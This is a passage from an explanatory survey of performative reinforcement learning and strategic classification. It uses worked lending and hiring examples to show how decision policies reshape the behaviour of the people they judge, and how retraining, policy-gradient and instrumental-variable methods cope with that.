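All these methods estimate or bound the effect of $do(\pi)$, which replaces the officer's rule with the policy $\pi$. The replacement changes only $f_A$. The parts of the model that determine customers' incomes, their spending and how they manage their accounts are assumed to stay the same, whether the lender randomises, finds an instrument or computes bounds. This assumption holds in the Atari tests, because Pong's opponent plays the same way against any player.

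If borrowers learn that the lender looks at phone bills, some of those with unstable incomes may make sure to pay theirs on time. Suppose the share of borrowers with unstable incomes who pay on time rises from 30% to 80%. Then 85% of all borrowers pay on time, and a lender that still relies on the old survey will calculate that 92% of them have a stable income, when the true figure is still 50%.

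## Theory: when the environment depends on the policy

When a bank charges more interest to customers it considers risky, some of them default because they can't meet the higher payments. The bank's predictions about who will default therefore affect who does. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020. In their framework, using a model with parameters $\theta$ produces the data distribution $D(\theta)$. The bank wants the model with the smallest error on the data that model will produce, but when it retrains, it only has data from when its previous model was in use.

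Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions. They use a family of MDPs, one for each policy $\pi$ that a lender might deploy, with transition probabilities $P_\pi$ and rewards $R_\pi$. In the standard model, neither depends on the policy. They take this dependence as given and do not address why individual borrowers respond as they do.

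### Two policies, four values

Once the environment depends on the policy, a policy no longer has a single value. Mandal and colleagues write the value of policy $\pi$ in the environment produced by policy $\pi'$ as

$$V^{\pi}_{\pi'} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{\pi'}(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P_{\pi'}(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t).$$

The superscript is the policy that makes the decisions, and the subscript is the policy to which people have adapted.

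Suppose a lender can be lenient or strict. While it is lenient, applicants have little reason to make their applications look better, so a strict rule would easily identify those likely to repay. Once the lender becomes strict, some good customers leave for a rival and some bad ones learn what to put on the form. Both rules then earn less than they would have before the change.

| | Borrowers have adapted to lenient lending | Borrowers have adapted to strict lending |
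|---|---|---|
| Lender decides leniently | 10 | 2 |
| Lender decides strictly | 14 | 6 |

The lender starts out lenient and earns 10. It correctly estimates from its data that a strict rule would earn 14 from the present borrowers, so it switches, expecting to gain 4. Borrowers then adapt, and it earns 6, which is 4 less than it earned under the lenient rule. When it retrains on the new data, it finds that strict lending earns 6 and lenient lending would earn 2, so it stays strict. Every later round of retraining has the same result.

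The lender's estimates are all correct, but it makes the mistake of comparing 10, which it can keep earning, with 14, which it can earn only until borrowers adapt.

A *performatively stable* policy $\pi_S$ is the best one in the environment it produces, and a *performatively optimal* policy $\pi_O$ earns the most when each policy faces its own environment:

$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\pi_S}, \qquad \pi_O \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\pi}.$$

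A stable policy has the highest figure in its own column of the table, while the optimal policy has the highest figure on the diagonal. Strict lending is stable. Lenient lending is optimal, with 10 on the diagonal against 6 for strict lending, but it is not stable because a lender that retrains will abandon it.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, split the result of switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ into two parts:

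$$V^{\pi}_{\pi} - V^{\pi'}_{\pi'} = \big(V^{\pi}_{\pi} - V^{\pi}_{\pi'}\big) + \big(V^{\pi}_{\pi'} - V^{\pi'}_{\pi'}\big).$$

For the switch to strict lending, this is $(6-14) + (14-10) = -8 + 4 = -4$. Ordinary retraining accounts for the 4 but not the −8.

How much reward a lender loses by using a stable policy depends on how strongly people respond to it. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the learner plays $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ yields a reward of $\tfrac12 - \epsilon\theta$ and $b$ yields $\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta$. Action $b$ never yields less than $a$, so always playing $b$ is stable, with a reward of ½ per step. Playing $a$ a quarter of the time increases the reward for $b$ and raises the average to $\tfrac12 + \epsilon/8$, which is optimal. Since $\epsilon$ is below ¼ in the example, the stable policy's reward is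 at most about 6% below the optimum, compared with 40% for the lender in the table. They also prove that, with a suitable penalty of the kind described below, retraining leads to a policy that gets closer to the optimum as the environment's sensitivity to the policy goes to zero. A lender whose customers barely respond can therefore retrain in the ordinary way.

The strict lender may not even be able to check the 2 in the table. Mandal and colleagues point out that after each deployment, the learner observes the new environment only through its own policy. It then faces the offline learning problem again, without overlap for any class of applicants it now refuses.

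### Repeated retraining, step by step

In repeated retraining, the lender deploys a policy, waits for people to adapt, and estimates the resulting transition probabilities $P_t$ and rewards $R_t$. It then computes the best policy for $P_t$ and $R_t$ as though they were fixed, deploys that policy, and starts again.

The loop may never settle. In the earlier toy example, a lender's profit is $10\theta - \theta g$, where $\theta$ is the weight its rule gives to low card use and $g$ is how much borrowers shift their balances. Suppose the weight can be anything from 0 to 20, and $g$ becomes equal to the weight after each deployment. With no shifting, the best weight is 20. Once $g$ is 20, each unit of weight lowers profit by 10, so the best weight is 0. Borrowers then stop shifting, and the lender goes back to 20.

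A penalty on large weights can stop the cycle. If the lender maximises $10\theta - \theta g - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$, its best weight is $(10-g)/\lambda$, provided this lies in the permitted range. With $\lambda = 2$ and a starting weight of 0, the successive weights are 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 3.125, approaching 3.33. Each round halves the distance to that point, because borrowers change $g$ by one unit for each unit of weight and the lender changes the weight by half a unit for each unit of $g$. In general, each round multiplies the distance by $1/\lambda$, so the weights converge whenever $\lambda$ is above 1.

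The penalty also affects the lender's final weight and profit. At a weight of 3.33 the lender earns 22.2, close to the maximum of 25, which it would earn at a weight of 5. With $\lambda = 10$ the loop converges much faster, but to a weight of 0.91 and a profit of only 8.3.

Mandal and colleagues do the same for a whole MDP. Their variable is the *occupancy measure* $d(s,a)$, the discounted number of times that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. In round $t$ it solves

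$$\max_{d \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} \Big[ R_t(s,a)\,d(s,a) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,d(s,a)^2 \Big]$$

subject to a condition for every state $s$:

$$\rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P_t(s \mid s',a)\,d(s',a) = \sum_a d(s,a).$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The condition requires visits to a state to equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. The squared term, called the *regulariser*, gives the problem a single solution that changes gradually when the environment does. Without it, a tiny change in rewards could make the learner jump from one action to another.

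People's responses must be gradual too. The *sensitivity condition* requires constants $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ such that, for any two occupancy measures $d$ and $d'$,

$$\|R_d - R_{d'}\| \le \epsilon_r \|d-d'\|, \qquad \|P_d - P_{d'}\| \le \epsilon_p \|d-d'\|.$$

Retraining then converges to a stable policy of the regularised problem for the same reason as in the toy example. A change in policy causes a bounded change in the environment, which causes a bounded change in the next policy, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the product of the two bounds smaller than one. The proof is harder than in performative prediction because $P_t$ appears in the balance condition, so the set of achievable occupancy measures changes every round. Mandal and colleagues handle this by working with the dual problem, which has one Lagrange multiplier for each state.

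With $S$ states, their theorem asks for

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

This condition is very demanding. With ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both sensitivities at 0.01, $\lambda$ must exceed about 1.97 million. If no single reward is above 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10. A penalty that large outweighs profit, so the learned policy is close to the one that spreads its decisions most evenly.

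In practice, much less may be enough. Mandal and colleagues tested retraining on a gridworld, where a learner moves from a start to a goal across squares with different penalties. Other agents, each with a slightly different map, adapt to the learner's policy and can override its moves by taking a penalty. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, retraining converged when these agents adapted smoothly but did not converge when they switched abruptly. When the learner had to estimate the new environment from samples, it settled near the stable policy, and closer to it with more samples.

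### When people take time to adjust

The loop assumes that borrowers have finished adapting before the lender retrains. In 2024, Ben Rank and colleagues dropped this assumption and let the environment adapt only partially after each deployment. Their method, mixed delayed repeated retraining, waits between rounds and combines data from several deployments. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, this speeds up convergence, but the method still converges to a stable policy.

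The strict policy looks good for a while when borrowers adjust slowly. If the figures in the table are quarterly profits and borrowers complete half of their remaining adjustment each quarter, a lender that turns strict earns 14 in the first quarter, then 10, 8 and 7, approaching 6. A lender that ended its trial after one quarter would conclude that the policy had succeeded.

Waiting longer corrects the estimate for strict lending but doesn't lead the lender back to lenient lending. At every point, strict lending earns 4 more than lenient lending would earn from the same borrowers. The only sign of trouble is in the old accounts, which show that the lender used to make 10, and the lender might blame the economy or a competitor for the drop.

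Basu and colleagues build gradual adjustment into a small loan model. Applicants' credit scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_t$, applicants with higher scores are likelier to repay, and the bank approves those above a (slightly blurred) cut-off. The mean then moves according to

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,\mu_t + \beta f(\text{approval rate}),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback. They compare the cut-off that is best for the initial applicants with the one that is best once the mean has settled, and in simulations with $\beta = 0.5$ the two earn different average profits. The model is a useful illustration of how approvals might change the pool of applicants. But the function $f$ is an assumption, not an estimate from credit data, and no applicant in the model games anything.

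### Aiming for the optimum

To find the optimal policy, a learner has to include people's response when it estimates the effect of a policy change. For the toy lender at a weight of 6, the direct gain from more weight is 4 and the loss from borrowers' response is 6, so the true slope is −2 and the lender should reduce the weight. If the lender instead took small steps based on the direct gain alone, it would reach a weight of 10, where it earns nothing.

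A lender can measure the true slope without understanding how borrowers respond, by deploying two nearby policies and letting borrowers adapt to each. The lender earns 24.19 with a weight of 5.9 and 23.79 with a weight of 6.1. Dividing the change in earnings, −0.40, by the change in weight, 0.2, gives a slope of −2.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziyi Chen and Heng Huang, turns this into an algorithm. A policy for an MDP has many adjustable probabilities, so the algorithm picks random directions, nudges the policy forwards and backwards along each, and averages the results to estimate the slope. It then moves the policy a small fraction of the way towards the policy that would be best if that slope held everywhere (a Frank-Wolfe step).

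An algorithm that follows the gradient uphill can stop at a local maximum that is not the best overall. Chen and Huang rule this out with a condition called *regulariser dominance*. Their objective includes a bonus for randomness, $-\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, and if this bonus is strong enough relative to the environment's response, any policy with no uphill direction is optimal. They also assume that the response is smooth and that every policy visits every state often enough. Under these conditions, the algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum of the objective with the bonus. The number of policy evaluations it needs grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many evaluations.

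Their experiment has five states, four actions and $\gamma = 0.95$. The reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy chooses it, and the transition probabilities also depend on the policy. Both methods start from the policy that chooses each action with probability 0.25. Every action then has a reward of 0.25, so retraining keeps this policy for the whole run. The new algorithm moves away from it and reaches a higher value. Without the bonus, the starting policy has a total discounted reward of 5, compared with 20 for a policy that always chooses the same action.

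This example clearly shows that retraining can get stuck, but it does not test the theorem. Because the four actions are interchangeable, the slope is zero at the policy that chooses them with equal probability, even though that policy is not optimal. The dominance condition therefore fails in the environment where the algorithm succeeded. This is encouraging because the method may also work in cases the proof doesn't cover, though without a guarantee.

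Basu and colleagues calculate the slope from a model of the response instead. Their algorithm, performative policy gradient or PePG, averages the following sum over many runs:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \Big[\hat A_t \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi_\theta}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\big) + \nabla_\theta R_{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

$\hat A_t$ is how much more the learner earned from step $t$ onward than it earns on average from that state. Multiplying it by the change in $\log \pi_\theta$ gives the ordinary policy gradient. The term with $P$ adds the policy's effect on where actions lead, and the term with $R$ adds its effect on rewards. In the toy example, the ordinary gradient is the 4 and the reward term is the −6.

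The calculation needs fewer trial deployments, but the lender must know how $P$ and $R$ change with its policy. Basu and colleagues work out the case where $P$ and $R$ are given functions of the policy's parameters. A lender is not given these functions and would have to estimate them from past policy changes.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. The abstract of *Performative Policy Gradient*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports convergence to performatively optimal policies, which it describes as policies that "remain optimal under the distribution shifts induced by themselves". That describes stability, and lenient lending would not meet that definition. The theorem for the worked-out case also allows a remaining gap of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest possible reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, every policy's value lies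 between −10 and 10, and the permitted gap is about 10.

The experimental results were more favourable to PePG. Basu and colleagues ran it for 1,000 rounds on a gridworld, with 20 random starts, and compared it with the retraining methods of Mandal's and Rank's teams. PePG's value rose from around 0 to about 18, or to about 11 with a bonus for randomness. Mandal's method stayed near 0 and Rank's made no notable progress. The retraining methods did find policies that stop changing, as they were designed to, while PePG's policy was still changing at the end of the run.

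### Stability by mixing policies

When people respond abruptly, there may be no stable policy to find. Mandal returned to this problem in September 2026 in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, where the learner draws a policy at random from a mixture $\mu$ at the start of each episode. The mixture is *globally stable* if no fixed policy would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the mixture produced. The shortfall is

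$$\text{Gap}(\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mu}\big[V^{\pi'}_{\pi}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mu}\big[V^{\pi}_{\pi}\big].$$

Earlier in 2026, Gabriele Farina and Perdomo had shown that mixing makes stability achievable in performative prediction, however abruptly the data respond. Mandal shows that this result extends to sequences of decisions only for *local stability*, which roughly means that the learner cannot gain by changing its choice in one state at a time.

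A two-stage version of his counterexample shows the difference. At each stage the learner picks action 1 or action 2. One action always succeeds and the other fails half the time, and the learner gets a reward only if it succeeds at both stages. The environment has two versions, one in which action 1 always succeeds and one in which action 2 does, and each policy faces the version in which it does worse. Suppose the learner mixes two policies that choose almost evenly, one slightly favouring action 1 and the other action 2, so that it faces each version half the time. It then passes each stage with a probability of about 75%, and both stages with a probability of about 56.25%.

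Switching to "always action 1" at one stage gains nothing, because the benefit in one version cancels the loss in the other. Switching at both stages gives a success rate of 100% in one version and 25% in the other, an average of 62.5%. In the limit of exactly even choices, the mixture is locally stable but not globally stable. Mandal proves that every mixture in this environment has such a gap between local and global stability.

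His algorithm for local stability raises the probability of actions that have done well, giving more weight to states the learner visits often. It needs no assumption about how the environment responds, but it may need many deployments. With ten states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is about 35,000 policies to reduce the gap to 1, on a scale where the highest possible value is 10.

For global stability, he assumes that the transition probabilities stay within a distance $\epsilon_P$ of a fixed reference but may change abruptly within that range. The gap then falls to at most $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.01$, this bound is 9, again on a scale of 10, so it rules out almost nothing. He calls an error floor proportional to $\epsilon_P$ unavoidable, but proves this only for learners with a limited number of trial runs. For learners with unlimited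 data, he proves a floor proportional to $\epsilon_P^2$, which is far smaller.

The counterexample also depends on an environment that always turns out badly for the learner, but borrowers act in their own interest, which often means repaying. A more serious concern for a lender is that a stable mixture can be unprofitable, because the stability of a mixture, like that of a single policy, is judged only by comparing policies within environments that already exist.

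### Updates that look better and do worse

A lender that regularly retrains its model cares more about whether the next update will make money than about where the process ends. In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compare an update's gain in a test before deployment with its gain after deployment, once others have responded. For the switch to strict lending, the gain is 4 in the test and −4 after deployment.

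A test can be accurate overall and still fail on the updates that matter. Suppose 100 policies have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a test scores them all correctly except that it swaps the values of two neighbours. Its average error is only 0.0002. But if the training process proposes moving from the better neighbour to the worse one, the test approves the update and the lender loses money. Wang and colleagues use this construction to prove that no level of average accuracy short of perfection is enough by itself to prevent this. A training process that searches for high scores is exposed to this risk because it tends to find policies that the test overrates.

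They then measured such reversals in simulation. In 90 decisions, 30 each from two simple poker games and a multi-agent game suite called Melting Pot, they compared the updates that scored best on the pre-deployment test with those that did best after deployment. In 51 of the 90, the two sets did not overlap. A separate experiment with Leduc poker varied how long the opponents had to adapt. Of the updates that the pre-deployment test favoured, 2.5% made things worse when opponents adapted for one step, compared with 51.7% when they adapted for eight.

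The second result is more instructive for a lender because, like the quarterly profits of 14, 10, 8 and 7, it shows that a short trial can miss most of the damage. The size of the effect may be different in lending, because poker is a zero-sum game, whereas borrowers sometimes adapt in ways that help the lender.

Wang and colleagues also propose a method, PIVOT-KG, for a learner that can run only a few realistic trials. It estimates how far off each candidate's proxy score is likely to be and runs trials where the result could change the decision. *Regret* is the gap between the best available update and the chosen one. In a driving simulator with eight candidates and four trials, the method reduced average regret to 0.0055, from 0.0435 when trials were assigned at random. With two trials, it reduced regret from 0.046 to 0.009 in Leduc poker but barely changed it in the other poker game,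 and the Melting Pot result was too noisy to show whether the method helped. Targeting trials this way helps when they are precise enough to separate the leading candidates. A lender that must wait two years to see who defaults will often lack that precision.

### How far the tests are from a lender or an employer

None of these experiments uses data from lending or hiring. Basu and colleagues describe the gridworld as the only benchmark available for performative reinforcement learning. The researchers programmed the response themselves in every test, so they could rerun the same environment under another policy and attribute any difference to the response. A lender, however, sees only one history, in which interest rates, competitors and the job market change along with its policy.

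The number of deployments is a greater obstacle. Chen and Huang's experiment ran 401 rounds, each with 1,000 random directions and two evaluations per direction, for a total of 802,000 evaluations of a policy in its own environment. A computer did this in under two hours. A lender that tried one new policy a month would test twelve a year, each affecting real people. Retraining needs fewer deployments, but even if each round halved the distance to the stable policy, Mandal's bound would give 31 rounds to come within 0.01 of it (at $\gamma = 0.9$). With three months per round for borrowers to adapt, this would take almost eight years.

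Hiring fits the models even less well. A borrower may deal with the same bank for years, but most job applicants deal with an employer only once. An employer's policy therefore mainly affects who applies and how they prepare, before the first recorded state. Because of selective labels, the employer would also have to estimate this response from a sample that its own rule selected. The theory allows for limited overlap but not for hidden causes, because it assumes that the learner's own policy generated the data, without anyone's private judgement.

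Lenders and employers have one advantage over these algorithms because they often need to set only a few numbers. A bank with a single cut-off could raise it slightly in some branches and lower it slightly in similar ones, wait for customers to adapt, and compare profits, as with the weights of 5.9 and 6.1. This works if customers respond mainly to the rule at their own branch. It would fail for an online lender whose customers share tips across the country. The comparison also gives the slope of profit only near the present cut-off. To predict the response to a rule unlike any it has used, the bank would need to know what borrowers know about themselves and how hard it would be for them to change.

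## Theory: applicants with private information

Loan applicants usually know better than the lender how safe their jobs are, how careful they are with money, and how hard it would be to make their finances look better. Economists call these characteristics an applicant's *private type*. They affect both how applicants respond to the lender's rule and whether they repay, which makes private type a hidden confounder. Here the hidden cause links the outcome to the applicant's own behaviour, rather than to the loan officer's decision as in the earlier examples.

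Strategic behaviour can create this confounding where none existed. Suppose a lender's applicants all have $2,000 in savings, and half have secure jobs, which the lender can't see. Each $1,000 of savings adds $10 to the lender's profit on a loan, and a secure job adds $60. The lender then announces that savings will count towards the score. For every point of weight it gives savings, people with secure jobs save another $2,000 and the others save another $1,000.

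| Weight on savings | Secure job | Insecure job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 saved, $80 profit | $2,000 saved, $20 profit | $2,000 saved, $50 profit |
| 1 | $4,000 saved, $100 profit | $3,000 saved, $30 profit | $3,500 saved, $65 profit |
| 2 | $6,000 saved, $120 profit | $4,000 saved, $40 profit | $5,000 saved, $80 profit |

Before the announcement, savings were unrelated to job security. At a weight of 1, applicants with an extra $1,000 in savings bring in $70 more profit. A program trained on these records would estimate that each $1,000 in savings adds $70 of profit, seven times the real effect, because the applicants who saved more were those with secure jobs.

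### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic classification*, a field that grew up around a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues, studies decision rules that people know and try to satisfy. In the usual model, a person with features $x$ faces a rule $f$ and chooses the change $a$ that maximises

$$f(x+a) - c(a;x),$$

where $c$ is the manipulation cost. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of 700, a loan is worth $300 to each applicant, and every extra point costs an applicant $10. Anyone who starts at 670 or above will then pay to reach 700. If the extra points don't make anyone a better risk, the lender can restore its old standard by moving the cutoff to 730. But an applicant with an honest 710 must now spend $200 to get a loan that used to take no effort.

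This remedy makes sense only if the extra points are worthless. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by what happens to the outcome. If $Y$ is a person's outcome without any response and $Y_f$ is their outcome after responding to the rule, the improvement that the rule brings about is

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_f] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

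A rule with a positive $I(f)$ encourages improvement, and any other rule encourages gaming. In the earlier example of card use, shifting a balance to another card before the snapshot is gaming, and paying it off is improvement.

The definition averages over everyone, so it can hide differences in how people respond. If 60 of 100 borrowers shift their balances and the other 40 pay off debt, the rule counts as encouraging improvement even though most borrowers gamed it. A rule that nobody responds to counts as encouraging gaming, because the average change is zero.

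In hiring, it can be hard to tell which response an employer is rewarding. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The company's rule raises applicants' skill if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers merely contribute more, it produces more contributions without raising skill. The company's records could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that finding a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which, which is notoriously difficult from records alone.

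Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, give the example of a bank for which income affects repayment, while education predicts repayment only because both depend on social background. They prove that a rule based only on features that cause the outcome, such as income, can be free of errors once people have adapted. This requires that anyone whose repayment is in doubt can change those features enough to remove the doubt, and wants the loan enough to do so. Few borrowers can raise their income that much. Unless both conditions hold, a bank that ignores education gives up useful information in return for a rule that is harder to game.

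Rewarding a non-causal feature can also encourage improvement. A coding test measures skill without creating it, but an employer that rewards the score will get better engineers if practising is the easiest way to raise it, and won't if buying leaked answers is easier. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the result depends on whether it is easier to change the cause and the score together than to change the score alone.

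*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) considers people who can both game the criteria and improve. It includes a version in which each person meets whichever accepted criterion is easiest for them. If a bank accepts either a year of falling debt or one month of low card use, most applicants will keep their card use low for a month. Adding a criterion can therefore reduce the number of people who improve.

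### The lender's rule as an instrument

The lender can use the table of savings to avoid the confounding, even though it still can't see who has a secure job. When the weight rises from 1 to 2, average savings rise by $1,500 and average profit rises by $15, which gives the correct effect of $10 per thousand dollars saved. Job security can't explain the change in the averages because the same mix of applicants faced both weights.

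The lender has used its own rule as an instrument, an idea that comes from Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*. In their model, an applicant's type consists of their starting features $b$, their ability $\mathcal{E}$ to turn effort into better features, and an offset $o$ that covers everything else affecting the outcome. The lender announces weights $\theta$. The applicant chooses an effort $e$, at a cost of $\tfrac12\|e\|^2$, to raise their score. The best choice is $e = \mathcal{E}^\top\theta$, which gives

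$$x = b + \mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta, \qquad y = x^\top\theta^* + o.$$

Here $x$ is what the lender sees, $y$ is the outcome, and $\theta^*$ contains the true effects the lender wants to know. Ordinary regression of $y$ on $x$ is biased because $b$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $o$ may be related. For example, a secure job can make it easier both to save and to repay. *Two-stage least squares* instead estimates how much the features and the outcome each change with the rule, then divides the change in the outcome by the change in the features. With several features, the division becomes a matrix inversion.

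The rule is a valid instrument if it changes the features, affects the outcome only through them, and is independent of the applicants' types. Lenders often break the last condition by changing their rules when the economy changes. Suppose the lender raises the weight from 1 to 2 during a recession, when only a quarter of applicants have secure jobs. Average savings rise from $3,500 to $4,500 and average profit falls from $65 to $60, so each extra thousand dollars of savings appears to reduce profit by $5.

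The method also requires varied rules: to separate the effects of 20 features, the lender must have used at least 21. It can create this variation by randomly adjusting the weights around a reasonable rule, but small adjustments provide little information. Harris and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to $1/(\sigma^2\sqrt{T})$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each weight and $T$ is the number of applicants. If the lender halves the typical size of its adjustments, it needs sixteen times as many applicants for the same error bound.

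Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated university applicants based on the records of 1,000 real students. They set the true effect of SAT scores on college grades to zero and gave disadvantaged students lower starting scores and lower college grades. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 more SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 grade points, and more data did not correct the error. The estimate using the instrument approached zero over 5,000 rounds. The simulated applicants knew the rule and responded exactly as the model assumes, so the test confirms the calculation but does not show how real applicants behave.

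### From one decision to a sequence

Yu, Yang and Fan (2022), in *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning with a model that they call the *strategic MDP*. Each step has the following order:

1. The lender observes the state $s$ and takes an action $a$.
2. An applicant arrives with a private type $i$ and takes a hidden action $b$, chosen to maximise their own immediate reward given $s$, $a$ and $i$.
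3. The lender sees an observation $o$, which is the applicant's record after any manipulation.
4. The lender earns $r = R(s,a,o) + g$, where the noise $g$ depends partly on $i$.
5. The next state is $s' = G(s,a,o) + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ also depends partly on $i$.

In the savings example, the action $a$ is the announced weight, the type is job security and the ability to save, the hidden action is the effort to save, and the observation is the savings on the form. The state could be how much money the lender has left to lend. The action has to be the published rule because applicants respond to $a$, and the rule then determines whether each person is approved or refused.

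The confounding appears in the noise. Among all applicants who face a weight of 2, the effect of job security averages out. Among those with $6,000 in savings, it doesn't, since all of them have secure jobs. In symbols, $\mathbb{E}[g \mid s,a] = 0$ but $\mathbb{E}[g \mid s,a,o] \neq 0$. The true reward function therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\,R(s,a,o) - r \mid s,a\,] = 0,$$

and a similar equation holds for $G$. These equations use the state and the lender's past action as instruments.

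The equations hold only if the past decision-maker didn't know the applicant's type. If a loan officer senses which applicants have secure jobs and offers them different terms, $a$ depends on $i$ and the past action is no longer a valid instrument. The strategic MDP accounts for what applicants know about themselves, but not for what officers know about applicants. Both problems can arise in records from a company that lets its staff use their judgement.

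### How PLAN learns a policy

Yu and colleagues' algorithm, PLAN (pessimistic policy learning with algorithmic instruments), starts with a large set of candidate functions for $R$ and $G$. For each candidate, it searches for patterns of states and actions in which the candidate's errors don't average to zero. It keeps every candidate that does almost as well on this test as the best one, giving a set $\mathcal{M}$ of models that are still plausible given the records.

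The algorithm then rates each policy by its value under the least favourable model in the set and picks the policy with the highest rating:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} J(M,\pi).$$

This is the same cautious choice as with the worst-case bounds on credit limits. It protects the lender from policies that look good only because the records contain little about them. A longer log did not narrow the credit-limit bounds, but with a valid instrument, more data can rule out more models, so PLAN can be less pessimistic.

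The main theorem guarantees that the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of recorded sequences. If that limit were $8 with 10,000 sequences, it would be $4 with 40,000 and 80 cents with a million.

The bound also contains multipliers that more data may not reduce. One measures coverage, meaning how well the records represent the situations that the best policy would lead to. The records needn't represent other policies as well, because PLAN is cautious about those. Another multiplier measures how much past actions changed what applicants did. If the lender's old rules barely affected savings, dividing by that small change magnifies every error. The rate can also be slower than $1/\sqrt{K}$. For some flexible function classes with weak instruments, Yu and colleagues' bound shrinks only with a power of the logarithm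 of $K$.

Some lenders don't need an instrument. A lender choosing between weights of 1 and 2 for the same kind of applicants can compare the average profits of $65 and $80. These averages are unbiased because the applicants' types are independent of the weight. Hu, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Strategic Decision Making with Information Asymmetry*, acknowledge that the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning when the applicants in the data and future applicants come from the same population.

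The causal effect matters when the lender wants to use its records elsewhere. Suppose it plans to use a weight of 2 in a region where applicants have the same mix of jobs but will save an average of $7,000 because saving is easier there. With the true effect of $10 per thousand, it would predict a profit of $100. Regression on its records at a weight of 2 gives $40 per thousand and a prediction of $160. To make the correct prediction, the lender also has to know how people in the new region will respond. The old records can't provide this, so Yu and colleagues assume that the lender knows it when it plans, along with the distribution of types there.

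Hu and colleagues study a learner that keeps changing its policy as it collects data, so its actions depend on earlier results. Yu and colleagues' proof doesn't account for this dependence in the same way. Hu and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, the same rate as in PLAN's guarantee, with an extra factor for how different the target population is.

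### Applicants who return or plan ahead

PLAN's guarantee assumes that private types are independent across steps and independent of past states and actions. This is plausible if every step brings a new applicant. But each sequence then covers a period of the lender's business, perhaps a year of loans, and the theorem requires $K$ separate sequences. A bank with one loan book has one long history, which it could at best divide by branch or by year.

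If each sequence instead follows one person, $K$ can be in the thousands, but the types are unlikely to be independent. Yu and colleagues suggest that a job interview with several stages fits the model if one stage tests leadership and another tests technical ability. But a candidate who is well prepared or desperate for the job will be so at every stage. A borrower's job security also lasts for years and affects the balance that the lender records as next month's state. The state then carries information about the type, so it can't serve as an instrument.

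The model also assumes that applicants care only about their immediate reward. That assumption fits someone who applies once, but a regular customer might accept a worse deal today to get better terms later. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a person who thinks ahead in this way. In each round, the decision-maker asks the person to report their type, and the person may lie to mislead the learning algorithm.

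Their solution is to delay using each report. If a customer values a dollar next month at 90 cents today, a dollar in two years is worth only 8 cents, so the customer gains little by distorting today's answer. The algorithm's total loss over $T$ rounds, compared with the best policy, grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Lenders already wait a long time to learn who defaults, so a delay may hurt them less than it would hurt an online shop. The method still assumes that a new type is drawn at random in every round, so it doesn't cover a customer whose circumstances persist.

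### Effects that bypass the recorded features

A rule can also change outcomes in ways that the lender doesn't record. Suppose people take on extra work to save, and the work also makes them more likely to repay, adding $15 to average profit for each point of weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 2 now increases average profit by $30 and average savings by $1,500. The instrument therefore gives an estimate of $20 in profit per $1,000 of savings, twice the real effect.

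In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) allow for such hidden changes. Their example is a car insurer that gives discounts to people who take a driving course. The insurer records only the course, but people who take it may also learn safer habits. Harris and colleagues agree that the rule isn't a valid instrument in this model, and suggest that their own model suits cases where the hidden cause, such as social background, is hard to change.

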